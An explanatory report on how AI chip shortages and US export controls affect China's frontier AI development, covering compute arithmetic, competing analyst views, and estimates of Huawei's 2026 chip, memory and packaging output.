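# Whether chip supply limits China's frontier AI, and which AI capabilities need less compute

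## What AI compute is and why frontier models need it

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come mainly from American companies. The best Chinese models are some months behind. Companies in both countries train and run their models on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Chinese factories make fewer and weaker AI chips than the American company Nvidia sells. Analysts dispute how much that shortage limits Chinese AI. They disagree partly about what to count, because a country can have enough chips for one kind of work and too few for another.

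The United States deliberately deepens the shortage with export controls, rules that require a licence to sell or provide certain technology abroad. The controls aim to limit how much computing power Chinese developers can obtain. They cover advanced AI chips, the fast memory inside them and the machines that a Chinese factory would need to make equivalents.

Nvidia designs the AI chips that most of the industry uses. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, which designs the Ascend line. SMIC is China's leading contract manufacturer of processors, and CXMT is the country's largest maker of memory chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese companies that mainly develop AI models. Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing), ByteDance (TikTok) and Tencent (the messaging app WeChat) are internet companies that develop models alongside their older businesses.

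### What an AI chip does

A neural network holds a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It multiplies numbers that represent those tokens by its parameters and adds up the products, repeating this through many layers to predict the next token. Each multiplication or addition is an operation, often written FLOP. Compute is the amount of this calculation that is available or used. Most of the operations do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units working side by side does them far faster than an ordinary processor. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures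 nearly all of these chips.

A chip is usually a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. Factories print many copies of it on a wafer, a disc of silicon that is typically 300 millimetres across, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Each generation of manufacturing, or process node, has a label such as 7 nm or 3 nm, and a smaller number means more densely packed transistors. The share of dies that work is called the yield. It falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw.

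Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic die, where they hold the model's parameters and feed them to the arithmetic units. Logic and memory both rest on an interposer, a silicon base whose dense copper wiring joins them through thousands of short connections. A logic die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, so designers who want more speed put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

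The links between packages matter almost as much. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that work on one calculation and keep exchanging intermediate results. Inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. It can send only 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack, so engineers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside.

### Counting chips and operations

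Analysts compare chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

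The unit doesn't account for memory, links or software, which can make a large difference. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold.

Real workloads also run well below peak speed. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves, and the chip loses the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or other chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% utilisation for ordinary training on Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and links. For reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, they assume 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix, so that figure is uncertain.

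Training is the calculation that produces a model's parameters. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. A rule of thumb gives the cost of each:

- training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Many models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only a small part of the network. The parameters in that part are called active, and estimates of training compute for these models should also count only those.

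The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, according to the appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the same figure, and researchers still do, for example in *Truncate or Not?* (2026). The rule leaves out most of the compute for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention typically took under 10% of the compute in the models that the GPT-3 paper analysed, but it takes more per token as the text gets longer, so the rule can undercount for very long documents.

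Training a model with 10 billion parameters, all active, on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations. An H800 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 25% utilisation, the run needs about 67,000 chip-hours, or just under three days on 1,000 chips. At the rental price that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, it would cost between $100,000 and $200,000. Frontier runs can be more than a thousand times larger, though Anthropic has put most of the Claude models it released in 2026 at no more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses.

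The same model needs 2 × 10¹⁰ × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹³ operations to write a 1,000-token answer, which takes about a fiftieth of a second at the H800's peak speed. The training run used as much compute as three billion such answers. Inference will have used more compute than training once the model has generated more than three times as many tokens as it processed in training.

The answer takes much longer than a fiftieth of a second in practice, mainly because of memory. To write each new token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory. At 4 bits each, 10 billion parameters fill 5 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 can read 8 terabytes a second, so reading them takes about 0.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token would take the B300 about 0.0015 milliseconds, some 400 times less. Companies narrow the gap by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each reading of the parameters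 for many tokens. The chip can process a prompt's tokens together, so slow memory delays reading a prompt less than writing an answer.

### Why more compute gives better models

The case for large training runs rests on a pattern that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured in 2020. They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When model size and data grew along with compute, the loss fell smoothly, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase.

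A developer using the same methods as a rival but a tenth of the training compute should expect a loss about 12% higher. It is harder to say how much that matters to a user. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning. The 2020 curve also describes the methods of its time, and a developer with better methods can reach the same loss with less compute.

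### Four uses of compute

An AI company spends compute on experiments, on the final training run, on reinforcement learning and on serving users.

Researchers run experiments at many scales to find out what works, and these trial runs take most of the research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. They estimate the same share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. These figures are shares of spending. The final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

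The final training run produces the finished model. Denain and Wu count both pretraining and reinforcement learning as part of this run, but the two use hardware differently. Pretraining passes a fixed body of text through the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training shifts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. By the rules above, each token takes 2 operations per parameter to write and about 6 more to learn from, and the writing runs at the same low utilisation as inference. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Developers have used it more since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since then as in the two years before, which is consistent with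 reinforcement learning having sped up progress but does not prove it.

Serving users is inference for customers, and its weight varies enormously from one company to another. Epoch AI compiled the split for three developers from stock-market filings and, for Anthropic, from press reports:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
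| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to its IPO filing, as reported in Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

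A chip shortage can therefore affect some uses of compute and not others. The final training run needs a large block of well-connected chips for weeks, but it uses a small share of a company's compute, so a company short of chips can protect it by cutting elsewhere. If it cuts experiments, it learns more slowly which methods work, and its later models suffer. If it cuts serving, it has to ration access or raise prices, but the model stays as good as before. Serving can be spread over many sites, which makes it less dependent on fast links between them, but it needs plenty of fast memory, and its compute needs grow with the number of users. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

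A company cannot always move chips from one use to another. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon serve some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to use that capacity for research.

### Stock, yearly production and access

Figures on a country's chips can describe its stock, meaning all the working chips it has, or its yearly production. AI chips generally last several years, so a country can keep using imported chips after imports stop. Production determines how fast the stock can grow without imports. When production rises quickly, recent years account for most of the chips produced. If it triples every year, for example, the last two years of a three-year period account for 12 of every 13 chips. Epoch AI assumes a delay of 1.5 to six months between the sale of an Nvidia chip and its first use.

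The chips a country makes also differ from the chips its companies can use. Developers can import chips, buy smuggled ones, or rent time on chips in another country's data centre over a network, which is called remote access. Even a chip that a domestic company designs and sells may contain a logic die or memory from abroad.

Ownership of AI compute is a poor guide to who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they run on. Much AI compute is also used for other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably leaves the total under half. A country's total can therefore be several times what its leading developers have for their models.

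## Three views of how far chips limit China

People disagree about how much the chip shortage hurts China, though few dispute that Chinese AI companies would buy more and better chips if they could. Some think the shortage is the main thing holding the country back and expect the gap with the United States to grow. Others think Chinese companies are finding ways around it. A third group thinks frontier models get too much attention, because China can gain more by using AI in factories, hospitals and machines. Many people hold parts of more than one view, and several have money at stake.

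### Chips hold China back, and the gap will grow

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip that the United States had ever approved for export there. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued against the sale in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which would mean that the American lead rests on computing power alone.

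McGuire expects this lead to grow, because the controls on chipmaking machines keep Chinese factories from making denser chips. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025, and McGuire expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei plans to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, but McGuire calculates that Huawei's yearly output of computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2% over the same period, even under very generous assumptions about its factories. The compute used in a frontier training run has also grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so China's shortage could get worse even as its production grows. McGuire adds that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

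Part of this forecast depends on a roadmap Huawei published in September 2025, some of which it has since brought forward. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) considered the faster schedule and still thought Huawei would almost certainly not close the gap. They put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total compute produced, and expect it to stay there through 2030. McGuire forecasts a widening gap, but both forecasts could be right, because the ratio between the two companies grows whenever Nvidia speeds up, even if Huawei stays exactly four years behind.

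Epoch AI's researchers sounded more impressed by Chinese hardware a year earlier. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that the best Western chip was about three times as fast as the best Chinese one, down from about ten times in 2018. They still expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade, mainly because it could not make enough chips and its software was unreliable. But they wrote that this disadvantage makes training frontier models much more expensive for Chinese developers without preventing it, which is a weaker claim than McGuire's.

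Visitors to Chinese companies have heard about the shortage directly. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, toured most of the leading labs in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he described a "desperation for more Nvidia chips" and wrote that the lack of them limits everyone's progress. Staff spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference, though not for training. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reached the same conclusion after a ten-day trip, and repeated an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Both writers travelled in groups and visited Moonshot, so they may have heard some of the same people. Panellists at a Beijing forum in March 2026, including the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), also warned publicly of a compute crunch, according to Trivium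 China's *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026).

These reports show that Chinese developers want more chips, but not how much better their models would be with them. American developers want more chips too, and McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with US demand. Lambert also thinks Chinese labs are very good at following the frontier, partly because their researchers are more willing to do unglamorous work to improve the final model.

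Another view is that compute will matter more as AI improves. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Once AI systems can do research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at the same time. It can also run more AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its military. Parrack argues that this advantage gives the United States room to slow its frontier development, so not everyone who thinks chips are decisive wants a faster race.

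Lennart Heim made a related argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected China to match American models in 2025, but thought the more important fact was that the United States would still own far more chips to run its models. His forecast was too optimistic about China's models, but his distinction between having a good model and having enough chips to run it widely still holds.

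Some supporters of this view would profit from tight controls. One is Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Chinese ones. Its May 2026 essay *2028* describes a scenario in which Chinese companies catch up with American ones, and even overtake them, because the US government has left loopholes in its controls on compute.

### China can work around the shortage

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the United States should keep selling chips to China. In 2025 he said that China had made "enormous progress" and was "right behind us", remarks that Blablová and Rahman quote and dispute. He also lobbied President Trump personally that year, warning that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion without sales to China and that America needed those sales to keep its lead in AI. Huang may be right, but Nvidia would gain a great deal if Washington agreed.

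Huang has since acknowledged smuggling. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for profit and of lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Smuggling gives some support to both sides of the wider argument. It shows that some chips get past the controls, but smugglers would have little business if Chinese chips were plentiful and nearly as good.

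Hugging Face, which doesn't sell chips, has made a more detailed case. It runs a website where developers share open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) concludes that what began as a blockade "has paradoxically become a catalyst". According to the paper, Chinese labs could no longer count on Nvidia after the American controls of October 2022, so they looked for methods that needed less compute, published what they found and built on one another's work. They also started to help Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware and software. By late 2025 DeepSeek was releasing models that ran on chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon from the day they came out. Two Chinese companies had even done some training on Chinese chips. Ant Group used them in a mix that included Nvidia's, and the search company Baidu used more than 5,000 of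 its own.

Hugging Face writes that the controls "correlate" with faster chip production and that scarcity "likely" encouraged the new methods, but it mostly avoids claiming that the controls caused these changes. That caution is sensible because efficient methods save money even when chips are plentiful, and Chinese labs might have developed many of them anyway. Hugging Face also benefits when open models are popular, and developers have already built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on its site.

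Huawei's executives agree that compute is crucial but say that Huawei can supply it. Xu Zhijun, one of the company's rotating chairmen, called computing power "the most critical element" for China in September 2025 and promised to double performance nearly every year, China Economic Review reported. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had admitted a few months earlier that its chips were a generation behind. The company plans to join thousands of them so that they work, in Xu's words, as "a single logical machine". Xu was confident that one such system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, would remain the most powerful of its kind for several years, Fortune (2025) reported. Huawei, like Nvidia, was promoting its own products. McGuire replies that Huawei makes too few chips to build many of these systems, each of which uses 8,192.

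The most recent evidence for this view comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI conference held in Shanghai in July. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese labs now treat scarce compute as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The shortage still burdens them, partly because their engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind and that frontier training still depended largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in other countries. A US rule of November 2026 restricts that route. Graylin accepts that the controls do real harm to China's AI efforts and that China is not cleanly getting around them at the frontier. But Graylin expects less benefit from tightening them further, because Chinese companies have now organised themselves around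 the shortage.

Paul Triolo was more optimistic about Chinese hardware. He saw many more Chinese companies showing large clusters of chips than a year before, and noted that Zhipu had trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. He thought the Atlas 950 could change the situation once leading developers had tested it. Still, he expected Moonshot to keep its most important pretraining on Nvidia chips as long as it could get thousands of them. If that is right, the leading labs have coped with the controls partly by finding other ways to use American chips, and would be in trouble if they lost those options.

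### Much of what counts lies outside the frontier

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, accepts most of what McGuire says about frontier models. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China on April 16, 2026, Chan (2026) said the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can. He thinks the competition is broader than that. Some Chinese companies talk about AGI, but the government mainly wants a technology that raises productivity in manufacturing, health care, research and public services. China is therefore also competing to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them and build AI into physical products.

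China is doing well in some of these areas. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan acknowledges that American companies lead in self-driving cars and have some of the best models for robots, but thinks they may struggle to make as many robots. Chan says little about the military beyond noting that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

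*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes two ways AI improves through use and explains why export controls might miss much of China's progress. Ngor Luong is an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. In the digital loop, companies release open models, people use and improve them, and better models attract more users. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots use AI, and companies use the resulting data to improve it. The controls mainly affect the digital loop, because training frontier models takes advanced chips. The physical loop depends less and less on the best chips, because factories can run smaller or more efficient open models on lesser hardware. China's government encourages the physical loop by formally treating data as a factor of production and letting companies count it as an asset on their balance sheets.

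Luong's conclusion depends on industrial data being valuable enough to give China a lasting advantage, and Luong claims only that it "may" be. Health care could be a stronger case. One company told Graylin that it had free access to the records of about 300 million patients a year. Graylin knows of no comparable arrangement in the United States or the European Union, and chip export controls cannot take such data away.

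It is unclear whether China chose this approach as a strategy or is making do with few chips. Luong leaves the question open, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points to both industry constraints and government policy. If Chinese companies turned to cheap models and factory uses because they could not compete on compute, their success there partly reflects how much the shortage has held them back. They might also return to frontier models if they could get more chips.

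The other objection is that useful AI may need a lot of compute. Parrack counts the ability to run many AI workers as one of the main benefits of having more chips, and by that standard China's shortage should limit how widely it can deploy AI. Compute may limit robots too. Graylin thinks Washington underestimates China's advantage in robot hardware, but he also thinks software and training hold Chinese robots back, and that this is the part "most exposed to compute restrictions". Unitree's sales figures are weak evidence about the software and training.

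### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Chan and Hugging Face both think American controls have helped the industry they were supposed to hold back. Hugging Face says Chinese developers rarely took Chinese AI chips seriously before 2022. They could buy Nvidia's, so Huawei and Cambricon had few demanding customers. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a large market at home and gave developers a reason to help fix their products.

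According to Chan, China's leaders also responded to two rounds of American controls by trying to build almost the whole chip supply chain at home. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories and kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, out of China. The Biden administration restricted AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Chinese companies had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term.

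McGuire instead reads Huawei's record as "evidence that the controls are working". More effort has not produced chips comparable to Nvidia's, because SMIC cannot get past the 7 nm node without better machines. The market-share figures don't show which reading is right, since a Chinese company's share can rise simply because its customers cannot buy the alternative. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Chan notes that it set out in 2014 to lead the world in every major part of the business by 2030. In 2018, after American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE, Xi Jinping told scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies, as Kristy Loke recounts in the report by Graylin and colleagues. Some of the later investment would probably have happened without the controls.

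Much of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of control as one. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, while restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many good chips Huawei can get made. Until China can make those machines itself, the two together should leave its chip industry with ample demand and state support but too little output. Somala and Bye do not expect China to make the most advanced machines until after 2030, so McGuire could be right about this decade and Chan about the next.

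Selling more Nvidia chips to China might not slow Huawei down. McGuire argues that China is so short of compute that imported chips would add to Huawei's output rather than replace it. The Chinese government may also protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does. Hugging Face cites reports that in late 2025 Chinese regulators told companies to cancel Nvidia orders. McGuire thinks China's refusal of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, was probably a tactic to get permission to buy better ones. If the refusal was instead meant to help Huawei, the push for self-sufficiency would continue even if the United States dropped its controls.

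### The questions that divide them

Much of the dispute turns on questions that evidence could answer:

- How many AI chips can China make each year? McGuire and Epoch AI would be wrong if Huawei's output of computing power started to grow much faster than Nvidia's.
- How many more can Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent? This depends on enforcement, and perhaps on money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan thinks limited capital holds Chinese labs back alongside the controls, but McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they cannot get the chips.
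- How much compute does a frontier model need, and can any one Chinese developer gather that much? A large national total would not help if dozens of companies divided it between them.
- How usable are Chinese chips? The best test is whether developers complete large training runs on them, how long the runs take and how often they fail.
- How far can better methods replace chips? American labs can copy any method that Chinese labs publish, so it narrows the gap only if it helps the labs with fewer chips more.
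- What does the gap between Chinese and American models show? If chips are the main limit, the gap should widen as American companies add compute faster. A steady gap could mean that chips matter less, or that Chinese labs are learning from American models.
- Which capabilities need little compute? Luong's argument is strongest for systems that companies can both train and run on modest hardware, and weaker for any that need a frontier model or a great deal of inference.

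## How many AI chips China can make

The AI chips that Chinese companies make in 2026 are probably equivalent to a little over a million Nvidia H100s (H100e), while Nvidia's are equivalent to about 23 million. Both figures rest mainly on Epoch AI's separate models of Huawei's and Nvidia's production. Later years are harder to forecast because output depends on which part of the chip runs short first: working logic dies, fast memory or the package that joins them. China has trouble making enough dies and memory, and memory was probably the scarcer of the two in 2026.

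### Logic dies without the best machines

Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine lines because of its short wavelength. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation of chips, fits about 224 million.

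SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC needs about three for similar work. New capacity that SMIC opens in the spring will therefore add few chips to that year's total, though a slow production line can still make many chips a year once it is running.

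Controls on chipmaking machines have not stopped SMIC from expanding. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes several gaps in the controls. The US usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from its own rules and relies on their governments to pass matching ones. Those governments often act six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of machines. The Dutch company ASML could still sell China some DUV machines good enough for 7 nm chips. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to use in its own factories and partly to copy.

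Chinese toolmakers are further behind. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) points to a new lithography machine that a Shanghai company exhibited in November. But it is a "dry" machine, which is simpler than the immersion machines SMIC needs for 7 nm work.

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by a factor of two or more. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called those figures conservative. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of about 20,000.

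At first, Huawei got chips from TSMC as well as SMIC. It got around the controls by ordering roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues counted more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and expected Huawei to run out of them by about mid-2026.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

If a single flaw ruins a die and flaws fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies that work is

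yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with the processor in one of Huawei's phones, which has an area of 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, the defect density is −ln(0.70) ÷ 137, or about 0.0026 flaws per square millimetre. An 800 mm² die from the same production line would have a yield of exp(−0.0026 × 800), or about 12%. The 70% figure is an assumption. The formula also somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because designers can include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones.

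Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. At the same defect density, about 18% of these dies would work. The Ascend 950 series, which came out in 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and about 35% of those would work. Ignoring waste at the edge, a 300 mm wafer (about 70,700 mm²) holds 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones. About 19 of the larger dies would work, enough for nine 910C chips, compared with about 62 of the smaller dies, enough for 31 chips in the 950 series.

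Huawei's new 950 chips have less silicon than the 910C, so each does less arithmetic. A 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e, while Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.8 for a 910C. Epoch has to rate the 910C on 16-bit numbers because that chip cannot calculate directly with 8-bit ones. Huawei still gets about twice as much compute from a wafer of the smaller 950 dies as from a wafer of 910C dies. It switched to the smaller dies as its supply of TSMC dies ran down and it came to rely on SMIC, whose yields are lower than TSMC's.

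Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950 on 4-bit numbers, the smallest format that both chips support. If a B300 costs $40,000 and the 950DT, the version with faster memory, costs $20,000, Nvidia offers only 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. However, Epoch AI had no authoritative price for the 950DT. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei had since raised the chip's price by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce.

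### Memory

The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. On December 2, 2024, the US announced controls on sales to China and gave companies until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, and that China built up about 13 million stacks in all. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

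Epoch AI estimates how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei had left for 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million GB at 16 GB each. The chips Huawei finished by the end of 2025 contained about 97 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of packages fail, so making those chips used about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

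Smuggled memory is much harder to count. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, so that buyers could recover the memory. Epoch AI assumes that unusual rises in the two companies' monthly revenue came from smuggling, and converts that money into memory at $15 per gigabyte. It estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile to make 150,000 more 910C chips in 2026, and that memory smuggled in 2026 was enough for 80,000 950DT chips, but calls the result highly speculative.

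Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this trade had stopped, but that there could be others. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) suggests that some memory still gets through. Its sources said in October that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly turning to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times the normal price.

China's own supply of HBM comes mainly from CXMT. A factory makes HBM by stacking memory dies and connecting them with copper-filled holes through the silicon. The controls cover some of the machines for this work, but CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024, and Patel and colleagues say it could still get hole-forming machines from Japan. CXMT also had older, slower machines for bonding the dies. Inexperience with the machines may now limit CXMT more than a shortage of them.

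The most recent news fits that explanation. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making HBM3E, which brought in most HBM revenue worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. Reuters then reported that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of Reuters's sources said the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT still planned to start limited production by the end of December because its customers were so short of memory.

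Huawei has partly avoided the problem by using slower memory. The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT, but its memory is probably similar to the kind used in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large volumes. The 950PR can read 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so it is better suited to processing prompts than generating answers.

### Packaging

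China is strongest at packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory. Foreign companies have sent chips to Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and the export controls do not cover many of the machines the work requires.

Huawei will need skill in chip packaging to keep its promise of repeatedly doubling performance, which would make its 2028 chips four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process would raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. A larger package has more connections that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory. TSMC is also making larger packages for Nvidia.

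### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates production by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |
| Total | 1.5 million | |

Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Together, the 1.5 million chips provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, four times as many, and that they are on average nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's. Huawei's output of compute is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

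The 750,000 in the first row is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported, so half of the estimate depends on Huawei meeting it. Epoch AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This supports the estimate somewhat, but both reports describe what Huawei planned to make.

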